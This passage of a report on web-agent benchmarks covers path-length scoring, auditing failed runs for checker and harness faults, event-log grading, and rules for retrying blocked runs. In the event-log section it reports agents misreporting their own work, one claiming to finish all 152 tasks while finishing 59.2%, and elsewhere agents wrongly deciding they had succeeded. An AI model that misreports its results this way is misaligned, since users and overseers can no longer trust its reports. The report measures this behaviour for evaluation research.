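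|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 165 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 131 | 122 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127 | 106 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 117 | 122 | 51 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 117 | 106 | 56 | 69 |
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 88 | 27 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 40 | 22 | 32 |

Directions helped seven of the eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, solving 21 more tasks with directions than without. Its success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points without directions, which the paper reports as a relative drop of 16.5%. Some of the smaller differences could easily be chance, because each model tried each version of a task only once. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 22 tasks only with directions and 18 only without.

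The budget explains little of the effect. Across all eight models, removing the directions reduced the number of passes by 74 but added only 16 runs that reached a limit. In the other 58, the agent finished within the limits but got the task wrong. An agent that can't find the right setting apparently tends to change the wrong one or decide that it has succeeded, rather than keep searching until it runs out of steps.

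Viswanathan Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the four Claude and GPT models reach the limits mainly because they have trouble navigating, but this doesn't fit well with their results. The models reached a limit in 220 runs with directions and 226 without, so knowing the route made almost no difference. They may have had trouble after arriving, or they may have been slow. A model that takes more than 30 seconds per step will reach the ten-minute limit before the 20-step limit, and the published results combine the two.

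Loops explain some of these runs. GPT-5 mini set one site's cookies correctly, then kept opening and closing the cookie notice. If it continued until the step limit, it failed automatically despite having completed the task, though it would have passed under Terminal-Bench's rule. But the researchers reviewed 288 failures from the version without directions and found repeated actions in only 16, compared with incorrect navigation in 157. Gan and colleagues' audit of WebArena tasks, however, found that repeated actions without effect were the most common failure.

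Gemini 2.5 Pro had to make a Duolingo profile private, but it took an unusual detour and completed an introductory French lesson.

### Scoring the length of the path

A pass rate treats a direct run and a wandering run alike if both finish in time. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, gives less credit to the longer one. Researchers developed it for agents that move through buildings, and *StopWatch* (2026), a study of such agents, credits it to Anderson and colleagues (2018). For $n$ runs,

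$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\,\frac{L_i}{\max(P_i,L_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L_i$ is the length of the reference path and $P_i$ is the number of steps the agent took. The maximum in the denominator keeps the score from going above 1 if the agent finds a shorter path than the reference.

The solution to the wedding task lists 17 steps, and the replaying agent took 24, so its score is $17/24\approx0.71$. An agent that finished the task in 17 steps would score 1, and one that failed would score 0 no matter how few steps it took.

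The score is misleading if the reference path and the agent's path count steps differently, as they do in this example. Five of the 17 listed steps involve only reading or reasoning, such as comparing the two charts, and the list counts each form field as a separate step, whereas the replaying agent often filled in several fields at once. If steps are counted the agent's way, the direct route takes about 11 steps, which lowers the score to $11/24\approx0.46$.

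One SPL value can also describe very different agents. *SmallPlan* (2025) shows that an agent that fails half its tasks but takes the shortest path in the rest scores 0.5, as does an agent that completes every task in twice as many steps as it needs. Most users would prefer the second agent, so the success rate should appear next to the SPL.

Averaging steps over successful runs alone can make weak agents look efficient, because they mostly succeed at short tasks. In Wu and colleagues' test, the single-agent version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3.0 clicks in its successful runs and GPT-4o averaged 3.8, but Qwen answered only 16.0% of the questions, compared with GPT-4o's 33.8%.

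### A fairer baseline

Measuring an agent against the shortest path assumes that the agent already knows where the target is. *StopWatch* points out that no agent knows this in a task that requires a search, so it reports a second score that replaces the shortest path with the route of an expert program that also has to explore.

In the lamp shop, the shortest path has three actions, but a careful agent takes three, five or seven, depending on the order in which it opens the lamps. The table compares the shortest path with the average length of a careful search, which is five actions, and with the number of actions that were necessary in a given run. That number includes opening each decoy that could still have been the target at the time.

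| Decoys opened first | Actions taken | Score, shortest path | Score, average careful search | Score, necessary actions in this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average | 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

An agent that makes no mistakes averages only 0.68 when measured against the shortest path. With three decoys instead of two, its average would drop to 0.59, although it would search just as well. Comparing the agent with the average careful search is fairer, but still penalises it for bad luck.

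Suppose another agent opens Lamp A, goes back, opens Lamp A again, goes back, and then buys Lamp C. It also takes seven actions, so it scores 0.43 against the shortest path, the same as the unlucky agent. Only five of its actions were necessary, so under the last method it scores $5/7\approx0.71$, while the unlucky agent scores 1.

That last method needs a record of what each page revealed, which WebStep already keeps. However, it doesn't penalize an inefficient search strategy. If the shop had a filter for two-year guarantees, an agent that ignored it and opened every lamp would still score 1. On a site with such shortcuts, a better baseline is the average path of a skilled person or program that can use every tool on the site but doesn't know the answer in advance.

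## Telling an agent's failure from an environment's failure

A path score gives every failed run zero, whatever caused the failure. An agent that looped until step 50 scores the same as one that a CAPTCHA blocked on its first click, or one that bought the right lamp but failed because of a faulty checker. A designer has to separate these cases to learn anything about the agent from a score of zero.

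### Five questions in order

| Question | Evidence it needs | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the task possible? | A replay of a known solution, and the page that supports the reference answer | Broken task |
| 2. Did the site and the test software respond correctly? | Screenshots before and after each action, click positions, field values and network records | Environment failure, if the fault decided the result |
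| 3. Did the agent meet the goal? | The final page, stored data and full answer, compared with the instruction | Go to question 5 |
| 4. Did the checker see it? | The checker's rule and verdict | Checker false negative |
| 5. What did the agent do wrong? | The agent's reasoning and actions, and its behaviour on similar tasks | Unclear |

Reviewers judge the agent's actions last because knowing that a run failed can make reasonable actions look like mistakes. Suppose the lamp shop's basket stops working, and the agent presses "Add to basket" five times, reloads the page and then opens Help. The agent will look confused to a reviewer who starts with its actions, but one who tests the basket first will see that the agent had few better options.

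The second question needs care because an agent can meet a site fault and still fail for another reason. If a pop-up adds two steps to a run and the agent then buys Lamp A without reading the guarantee, the pop-up didn't cause the failure. The most direct test is to remove the fault and run the task again, as with the matched clean pages for pop-ups.

For the third question, the reviewer has to judge the result against the instruction before looking at the checker's rule. Otherwise the reviewer will treat the rule as the definition of success and can never find a mistake when answering the fourth question.

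Evidence that a task is possible can go out of date. A successful replay on a live site shows only that the task was possible on that day and from that network. *WebFovea* suggests storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the page that supports it, so that a reviewer can later tell whether the answer was ever right.

Some recordings don't contain enough evidence to answer a question at all, so "unclear" has to be an option throughout.

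### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues used a similar procedure in a July 2026 audit. They gave each failed run one of four labels: genuine agent failure, checker false negative, broken task, or unclear. The "broken task" label covers the first two questions, since it includes impossible instructions, outdated reference answers, and sites or test software that block the run. They diagnosed only the genuine agent failures.

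They sampled public recordings of agent runs rather than running agents themselves. The recordings included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and they kept only runs that the official checker had scored as zero. The 93 web runs in the final sample come from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which collected runs from agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. These models are now old. The other 57 runs come from three agents on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

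Dong and colleagues shuffled the runs with a fixed random seed and took them from each group in turn so that no one agent or application would dominate. They used eight of the resulting 158 runs to calibrate the labelling rules, then left those eight out.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. Their verdicts or diagnoses differed in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 and a sample of 30 others, also independently. If the two groups agreed, their label stood; otherwise, a majority vote decided. The labels for the remaining 46 runs come only from the two models.

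| Benchmark | Runs | Checker false negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts (both together) | Unclear | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 5 | 122 |

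Checker false negatives made up 10.7% of the failed runs and broken tasks 4.7%. With a sample this size, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be from 10% to 22%.

The benchmarks go wrong in different ways. WebArena's checkers rejected acceptable answers. In one task, an agent correctly listed the five of a books forum's top ten posts that recommended a single book, but was still marked wrong. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where they ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. OSWorld's checkers failed to recognize valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks was to report the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

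WorkArena, which tests office tasks in ServiceNow's business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. Its checkers look up particular records and fields, which leaves less room for interpretation than comparing written answers does. But with so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Without the desktop runs, the rates are 8.6% for false negatives and 5.4% for broken tasks. All five broken web tasks come from AssistantBench, the only one of the four web benchmarks that uses the open web. The other three had none in 70 runs.

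### How far the raters agreed

The two models gave the same verdict in 92.7% of runs. That sounds better than it is, because most of the runs were genuine failures and two raters who usually choose that label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The models' kappa for the verdicts was 0.71, which implies that they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Their kappa for the diagnoses was only 0.41. They disagreed about the verdict in 11 runs, and in another 63 they agreed on the verdict but not on the diagnosis.

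The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of 104 runs, with a kappa of 0.59. People and models agreed much less, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.32. The runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so the raters would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

Still, the number of wrong verdicts found depends heavily on the rater. On the same 104 runs, Claude found 8, GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each, and the other human group found 21.

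The models also missed more of the checker's mistakes without screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and found 8 checker false negatives instead of 14, while Claude changed 13 verdicts and found 6 instead of 10. Without screenshots, a rater has less evidence that the agent finished the task and is more likely to side with the checker. If a benchmark publishes only actions and scores, raters will therefore miss many of its mistakes.

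### What went wrong in the 122 genuine failures

For each genuine failure, the raters looked for the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later one was more obvious.

| Stage | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Broke part of the instruction | 18 |
| Planning | Kept returning to a plan that didn't work | 20 |
| Planning | Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 |
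| Execution | Chose the wrong place or control | 9 |
| Execution | Gave an invalid command | 6 |
| Execution | Lost information from an earlier step | 2 |
| Checking | Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 |
| Checking | Stopped too early | 8 |
| Checking | Missed a check or got it wrong | 4 |
| Other | Failed in some other way | 6 |
| Unresolved | The raters couldn't settle on a stage | 8 |

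The largest group, at 29.5%, repeated an action that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the page showed "No Results" and the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, although the screen never changed.

Under the labelling rules, repetition is a checking error if the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had failed, and a planning error if it had no other plan. The two can look identical in a recording, and the raters agreed only moderately on diagnoses, so the split between 36 and 20 is uncertain. The combined count of failures through repetition, 56 of the 122 runs (46%), is more reliable.

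The table has no category for decoy items. An agent that bought a decoy would probably count as breaking part of the instruction or missing a check, and those two categories contain 22 runs in total.

A diagnosis based on one recording is only a hypothesis. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test it. An AI model proposes a cause for a failed run, and a builder then creates new tasks that contain the same trigger in a different setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. The study covered 22 combinations of a model and a harness on tasks such as data analysis, customer service and information retrieval.

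They tested 119 explanations this way and counted an error as typical of the agent if it recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. Twenty explanations met this standard. For another 26 the error recurred less often, for 48 it never recurred, and 25 had too few new tasks to tell.

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, about half were for errors that never recurred. The agent may still have been at fault, since the proposed cause may have been wrong or the error may be rare. But this is a good reason not to describe an agent as "prone to" a mistake based on one run.

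### Correcting a score of 40%

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and the audit's rates apply to the 60 failures. About 6.4 of them are really completed tasks, and 2.8 come from broken tasks. Moving the first group to the passes and dropping the second gives

$$\frac{40+0.107\times 60}{100-0.047\times 60}\approx\frac{46.4}{97.2}\approx 47.7\%.$$

This calculation counts unclear runs as failures and assumes that the agent's benchmark has the same mix of faults as the five in the audit. The result would be 53.0% using WebArena's rates alone, 46.0% using AssistantBench's, and an unchanged 40% using WorkArena's.

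It also assumes that all 40 passes are correct. The audit didn't check this, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failed runs. Lù and colleagues looked at both passed and failed runs. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs and agreed with 83.8% of the passes the official checkers had awarded. The share was 100% on WorkArena's basic tasks, 79.0% on WebArena and only 25.0% on AssistantBench.

If 83.8% of the 40 passes are sound, 33.5 remain. Adding the 6.4 missed completions and dropping the broken tasks gives a success rate of 41.1%, so the net correction is very small.

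A less obvious assumption is that the agent is about as strong as those in the audit. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of completed tasks and never passes a failed one. If an agent completes 10 of 100 tasks, the checker rejects two of them, which is 2% of the agent's 92 recorded failures. If a stronger agent completes 80, the checker rejects 16, which is 44% of its 36 recorded failures. The share of recorded failures that are false therefore grows as the agent improves. The share caused by broken tasks also grows, because a stronger agent fails fewer of the working tasks.

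A rate based on completed tasks is therefore safer to apply to another agent. In the experts' review, the checkers recognised only 55.9% of the runs that had succeeded. At that rate, 33.5 correct passes per 100 tasks would imply that the agent completed about 60.

The corrected score can therefore be close to 40% or close to 60%, depending on which published rates a designer uses. None of these figures can replace a review of the benchmark's own runs, including a sample of passes as well as failures. Even that review leaves some doubt, because when a second expert relabelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on only 89.3% of them.

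### Why other studies report different rates

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a much lower rate of faults. They classified 940 failure records and traced 3.1% to the harness and 1.9% to formatting. The other 95.0% were substantive failures.

The main reason is probably that they had already removed most of the bad tasks. In 1,451 rounds of building, they rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or because an agent could pass by doing nothing. A reviewing agent then rejected another 638. In 255 rounds, it found that the checker imposed a requirement missing from the instruction, which is a common source of false negatives. Dong and colleagues audited benchmarks as published, without a filter of this kind.

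The units also differ, because one failed run can produce several of Huang and colleagues' records. A run with four separate agent errors, for example, counts four times.

A low rate of environment faults among failure records also doesn't show that the tests are sound. Huang and colleagues checked 20 of their environments by hand and found a wrong expected answer in one, and either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format in six. Some checkers, for example, required an exact order or spacing that the instruction never mentioned. Such a defect doesn't appear in the failure records if agents happen to guess the right format.

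*WebFovea*, which describes a vision-based agent, found a much higher rate in October 2026. The developer tested the agent on 100 public tasks on live sites. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, such as measuring global warming potential over 100 years rather than 20. The developer's network could not reach the sites for another 16 tasks.

The agent answered about 55 of the 100 tasks correctly in at least one run. Outdated answers and unreachable sites could account for up to 29 of the roughly 45 it never answered correctly, although the categories overlap slightly.

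This share is high partly because the sites are live and partly because of the counting method. The count takes the best result for each task across all runs, so an agent's occasional mistakes mostly drop out, while a site that never loads fails every time. The figure of 16 also depends on the network, since a tester in another country might be able to reach some of those sites.

Crashes in the agent's own software are harder to classify. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 11.76% of its 374 tasks, or about 44, failed to run with AWorld, an open-source agent framework, because the framework was unstable. Someone choosing a product should count these failures against AWorld, because a user would experience them too, but someone comparing the models inside it should not. So the tester has to decide in advance which parts count as the agent.

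### Faults between the model and the page

A fault in the harness can look just like poor reasoning. *WebFovea* divides each step into four stages, any of which can fail:

- **Parsing.** The software turns the model's reply into an action.
- **Execution.** The action takes effect on the page.
- **Feedback.** The software tells the model what happened.
- **Observation.** The next view shows the model what it needs.

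The most damaging fault was in execution. The software sent the model screenshots of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the service that ran the model shrank them to about 1,440 by 810. The model gave positions in the smaller image, and the software applied them to the full-sized page without scaling them up, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges.

In one case, the model tried to click a "Movie" filter about 379 pixels across and 528 down, but the click landed at 285 and 396. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would see a sensible plan and an unresponsive page.

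The developer noticed that none of 1,312 clicks had landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the page, and confirmed the cause with a test image that had markers at known positions. A version with the fix succeeded on 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8, and the share of tasks that reached the step limit fell from 67% to 4%. That version included other changes, but the misplaced clicks had been the main cause of the loops.

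A parsing fault made a data portal look like a dead end. The model sometimes added a stray formatting marker to its reply, and the software typed the marker into the portal's filter box. The portal searched for that exact text and correctly found nothing. The markers affected 15 of 305 runs. The developer could score 13 of those, and 12 failed.

Feedback can also mislead an agent. In one run, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the software checked only the main page and reported no change. The agent then abandoned the action.

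These cases cast some doubt on the audit's largest category. When a recording shows an agent repeating a click with no effect, the agent may be inattentive, or the software may keep clicking in the wrong place. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs both the position the model specified and the position where the browser clicked.

Responsibility for such faults depends on who supplied the software. The faulty scaling was in a template that a competition's organisers gave every team. An entrant who submitted it unchanged could reasonably have blamed the test. But if a team can edit the template, the harness is arguably part of its entry.

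### Is a task that every agent fails broken?

An environment can work correctly even when every agent fails it. Huang and colleagues replayed the reference solutions in nine such environments, and all nine passed. Discarding every environment that all agents fail would spare designers from reading recordings, but it would have thrown away these nine working tests.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Every environment had already passed a similar replay before testing began, so the replays mostly confirm that nothing had broken since. The sample is also small, because if a quarter of such tasks were broken, nine of them would still include no broken ones about 8% of the time.

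WebForge provides a larger test, with 934 tasks. Yuan and colleagues tried 14 model configurations on it in April 2026 and found 107 tasks that none completed, although the replaying agent had completed all 107. Most of these were designed to be difficult, with 69 from the hardest level, 23 from the middle one and 15 from the easiest.

But a successful replay doesn't prove that a task is fair. The replaying agent had the written solution, so it could succeed even if the instruction left out something essential. The 15 easy tasks therefore deserve a closer look. On average, more than ten of the 14 configurations solved each easy task, so one that none of them solved stands out.

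The rule also misses broken tasks that some agents pass. A CAPTCHA may block one agent but not another. A checker with the wrong expected answer may pass an agent that gives the same wrong answer.

A task that every agent fails is worth reviewing, but it shouldn't be discarded automatically. Reviewing these tasks should become more useful as agents improve, because agents will solve more of the tasks that are merely hard, and broken tasks will make up a larger share of those that every agent still fails.

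### Reading success from an event log

Much of the uncertainty so far comes from having to reconstruct, after a run, what happened during it. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, September 2026) instead has its sites log relevant events as they happen. When a product is added to the basket, for example, the site records the item and the quantity. The benchmark has six mock sites in Russian, for a marketplace, books, groceries, rail tickets, hotels and documents.

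Each task lists the events it requires, and a program checks the log for them. One rail task has seven conditions, covering the two cities, the date, the train, the fare type, the basket and the payment. An agent that chooses only the wrong fare type meets six of them and fails, and the log shows which one it missed. For quantities, the program normally uses the last relevant event, so an agent that adds two items and then a third fails a task that requires two.

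The test separately records whether the agent reports that it has finished. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log it finished only 59.2%. With OpenHands, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported finishing 46.1% of the tasks, but according to the log it finished 57.2%. It never reported finishing 18 of the 87 tasks it completed. The first agent leads the second by about 54 points in the agents' own reports, but by only two points in the log.

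Grading by event log can still produce a wrong result. If the site doesn't record a required event, the program marks a correct run as a failure. The program ignores the order of events, so it can't check tasks where order matters. An agent could in principle trigger the right events without understanding the task, although conditions that name a particular item or date make this unlikely.

The same sites can show whether an agent struggles with a particular control. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, which keep the instruction and conditions but change the interface. In 82 of the variants, only one setting changes. A rail task might use a pop-up calendar in one version and the browser's built-in date field in another.

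For a control $w$, let $D_w$ be the original tasks that have a variant with a different version of that control, and let $V_w$ be those variants. The sensitivity gap is

$$\Delta_w=\text{success rate on }D_w-\text{success rate on }V_w.$$

If an agent passes 80% of the tasks with the calendar and 50% with the built-in date field, the field probably caused the 30-point gap, because the request is identical in both versions. But the field also changes the layout and the number of actions, and the gap alone can't show whether the agent misread the field or the harness failed to operate it. Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet reported any of these gaps, because their published results combine the originals with the variants.

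### Who misread the date?

A date field caused most of the wasted steps in the replay of WebForge's wedding task. The trace that Yuan and colleagues published shows what the agent saw and did:

| Step | What the agent saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | An ordinary booking form | Entered "2026-05-16", 80 guests and the catering |
| 11 | Venue price "Unavailable/Unknown" | Added the contact details and clicked "Review Booking" |
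| 12 | Date "0516-02-02", venue price $0, total $7,920 | Went back to the form |
| 13 | The form, with the contact details still filled in | Entered "05/16/2026" and clicked "Review Booking" |
| 14 | "02/02/0516" in the date field | Cleared the field and entered "05/16/2026" again |
| 15 | A screenshot of the form, but text saying it was on the review page | Opened the form by its address |
| 16 | The old price estimate | Entered "2026-05-16" |
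| 17 | "02/02/0516" again | Entered "05/16/2026" |
| 18 | Venue price still $0 | Clicked the field and typed "05162026" |
| 19 | The top of the form | Clicked the field, typed "05/16/2026", then clicked the guest field |
| 20 | Venue price $3,200, total $11,440 | Continued with the booking |

Yuan and colleagues treat this as a fair test of whether an agent can handle real browser controls and recover from an error. The agent is arguably to blame, because it began with the year even though the field showed the month first, and it went on to the review page despite seeing the warning about the price at step 11.

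The software that controls the browser may also be at fault. The strange date looks like the result of typing "2026-05-16" one digit at a time into a field that expects the month, then the day, then the year. The first 2 becomes February, the next two digits become the second day of the month, and the last four become the year 0516. But year-first is the standard format for setting a built-in date field from code, and *WebFovea*'s software deliberately converts dates to it. The agent may therefore have chosen a reasonable format that the software entered incorrectly. The agent also tried entering the date with the month first at steps 13, 14 and 17, without success, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

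The site was also partly at fault. It accepted a wedding date in the year 516, charged nothing for the venue and let the agent continue to the review page. A simple check for past dates on the form would have caught the mistake.

Yuan and colleagues say the last click, on the guest field, made the price update. But the agent had also moved on to the guest field at step 10, so a missing click doesn't explain the first failure. At step 19 it clicked into the date field before typing, which it hadn't done in most earlier attempts, and this click may have mattered as much.

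Three tests could narrow down the cause. A person could type the date into the same form in an ordinary browser. If the price updates, the site can probably handle normal input. Running the same model with different browser-control software would show whether the software was at fault. Replacing the field with a calendar would show whether the agent could finish the booking without typing the date. A log of the keystrokes and the resulting field values would help with all three.

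This agent recovered, so only its wasted steps are in dispute. A weaker agent might have used up its budget at the same field. One reviewer could call that an agent failure, because the wrong date was visible on the page, and another an environment failure, because a person might never have had the problem. Until someone runs those tests, the run should count as unclear.

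## Scoring blocked runs and tasks that cannot be done

If a reviewer decides that the environment spoiled a run, the tester can count the run as a failure, exclude it, repeat it or replace the task.

| Treatment | When it works best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | Users would meet the same obstacle | The score may reflect the tester's network more than the agent |
| Exclude | The same tasks drop out for every agent, before any runs begin | Agents end up with different tasks, some easier than others |
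| Retry | The fault is temporary, such as a short outage | Retrying an agent's own mistakes gives it extra chances |
| Replace the task | The task can never work again, for example because its date has passed | The new task may be easier or harder than the old one |

### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks on live websites. The sites block agent A on 10 tasks and agent B on 30.

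| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 | 30 |
| Passed | 45 | 42 |
| Failed | 45 | 28 |
| Score if blocked runs count as failures | 45% | 42% |
| Score if blocked runs are left out | 50% | 60% |

Agent A leads by three points under one scoring method, and agent B leads by ten under the other. The lower scores estimate how often each agent would finish a user's task under these conditions. The higher scores estimate how often each agent succeeds when sites don't block it.

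Whether to exclude blocked runs or count them as failures should depend partly on why they were blocked. If B clicks so fast that sites take it for a bot, B is partly causing the blocks, and excluding them hides a weakness. If the tester ran B from a data centre and A from a home connection, counting the blocks as failures penalises B for the tester's decision.

Without any blocks, A could have passed from 45 to 55 tasks, and B from 42 to 72. If A had passed half of its blocked tasks, as it did with the rest, it would have reached 50. B would then have needed to pass nine of its 30 blocked tasks to overtake A. That is 30%, half its success rate on the other tasks, so B is probably the better agent unless its blocked tasks were much harder.

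### Comparing only the tasks both agents could attempt

B's 60% comes from 70 tasks and A's 50% comes from 90, so B may score higher partly because it skipped difficult tasks that A had to attempt. Comparing the agents only on tasks open to both removes this problem.

Suppose A's 10 blocked tasks are all among B's 30. That leaves 70 shared tasks, of which B passed 42. A also attempted 20 tasks that were blocked for B. If A passed five of those 20, it passed 40 of the shared tasks, and B's lead shrinks from ten points to about three. If A passed only one, it passed 44 of the shared tasks and beats B.

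The tasks with valid runs for every agent may still differ from the rest. *WebHarbor* (2026) compares three small agents on Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark of 300 tasks, and only 139 tasks gave valid runs for all three. Of those, 128 involve finding information. The benchmark has few other tasks, but the remaining 11 are far too few to show how well an agent makes bookings or fills in forms. The shared set also shrinks with each agent added to the comparison, which can change how the other agents rank.

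Excluding interrupted runs can also inflate scores, because agents tend to spend longer on tasks they end up failing, which gives an outage or a bot check more time to interrupt them. Suppose an agent would pass 50 of 100 tasks, but outages interrupt five of the runs that would have passed and 20 of those that would have failed. Excluding these runs leaves 45 passes out of 75, which raises the score from 50% to 60%. Using only shared tasks doesn't fully correct this, because each agent's hardest runs are still the most likely to be excluded.

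A tester who publishes the result of every task, with the blocked runs marked, lets readers calculate all of these scores for themselves.

### How many live tasks are lost

Live benchmarks lose many of their tasks. *WebHarbor* reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks in its experiments (roughly 114 of 300), and that website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated (roughly 141 of 643).

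An outdated task fails for everyone and needs replacing, but a blocked run may succeed on a retry, because the block may depend on the tester's network, the agent's behaviour or the day.

*WebHarbor* leaves invalid runs out of its main comparison on live sites, where its own agent scores 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web. If the sites blocked 38% of that agent's runs, counting those runs as failures would lower its score to about 44%.

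Screening sites beforehand doesn't solve the problem for long. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) excluded sites with strong bot protection from their Online-Mind2Web benchmark. They also checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web benchmark and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths.

It is safest to exclude tasks before the test. *Web$hell* (2026) drops 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because the Wikipedia data they need could not be downloaded. Every agent in the study loses the same tasks, and no agent's behaviour influenced the choice. The paper also drops questions from WebWalker's set when their source pages have disappeared or no longer support the answer. Only 420 of the original 680 questions remain, so its scores on that set are hard to compare with older ones.

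### Emergence WebVoyager's rules

Testers often don't state how they score blocked runs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published evaluations on WebVoyager. Only three, one of an agent called Wilbur and two of Agent-E, stated how they treated CAPTCHAs and rate limits, and all three counted them as failures.

The evaluations also excluded different tasks. Browser Use's developers removed 55 that they considered impossible, Skyvern's removed eight and Convergence's removed three. Browser Use scored 89% on the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523 passes. If it had failed all 55 removed tasks, it would have scored 81% on the full set. According to Akkil and colleagues, many of the 55 were merely difficult.

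Their own protocol, published in March 2026, has three rules:

- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires.
- The tester may retry a run only if an external problem, such as a CAPTCHA, rate limit or outage, clearly caused the failure.
- Mistakes in reasoning or navigation get no second attempt, and neither do bugs in the agent's software.

They also recommend running every agent from an address in the United States, because sites show different content and cookie notices in different countries.

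Letting a person solve CAPTCHAs keeps the task in the test without rewarding agents for defeating a security measure, a practice Akkil and colleagues consider ethically problematic. But the score then measures how well the agent does with a person available to help, and the same agent would do worse if a user left it to work overnight.

Under this protocol, OpenAI's Operator agent scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the new rules alone, because the tasks changed too. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any run that finished on the wrong website, whereas WebVoyager let agents fall back on other sites or a search engine.

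The rules for blocked runs probably didn't lower the score, because solving CAPTCHAs and retrying after outages can only help an agent compared with counting every block as a failure. Akkil and colleagues don't report how many runs needed a CAPTCHA solved or a retry, so we don't know how much the rules helped.

### Why only some failures should get a retry

The clearest retry rule comes from a test outside the web, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which gives agents electrical engineering problems such as calculating fault currents. The test software sorts failures by cause and retries only those due to infrastructure, such as a dropped connection or an exhausted usage quota. If the agent gives a poor answer, or no answer, while everything else is working, the run counts as a failure.

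Trashchenkov warns that retrying an agent's own failures would turn the test into a "best-of-N" search, in which the agent gets several attempts and keeps the best one. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of passing when nothing breaks, $q$ the chance that a fault spoils an attempt, and $n$ the most attempts allowed. If attempts are independent, the chances of a recorded pass are:

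$$\text{one attempt: } p(1-q)$$

$$\text{retry only after faults: } p(1-q^n)$$

$$\text{retry after any failure: } 1-\bigl(1-p(1-q)\bigr)^n$$

With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.2$, the score is 48% without retries. Allowing up to three attempts raises it to 59.5% if only faults trigger a retry, and to 85.9% if any failure does. Retrying only after faults brings the score close to the agent's true 60% but never above it. Retrying after any failure pushes it towards 100% as the number of attempts grows.

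A user couldn't reproduce that 85.9%. The test has a checker that signals when to try again, but someone who asks an agent to book a flight usually doesn't have one. The first two attempts might also have booked the wrong flights.

Retrying a task after a fault, rather than excluding it, keeps hard tasks in the test even if an outage interrupts them. But retrying does not help if a site blocks the agent every time. If the first attempt changed something, such as the contents of a basket, the tester must reset the site before the next attempt. A tester who labels an agent's mistake as an infrastructure fault also gives the agent an undeserved second chance.

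Trashchenkov therefore records how many attempts each result took and why the earlier ones failed, and reports scores with and without retries. The difference between the two scores shows how much the infrastructure affected the result.

### Keeping environment errors in the score

Lù and Reddy used a stricter treatment in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (April 2026), a study that trained small web agents on recordings of a larger model's runs. They retried each task up to 10 times "on failure" and counted any remaining environment errors as failed runs. They describe the retries as a remedy for crashes and timeouts, so they presumably didn't retry wrong answers, which would have heavily inflated the scores.

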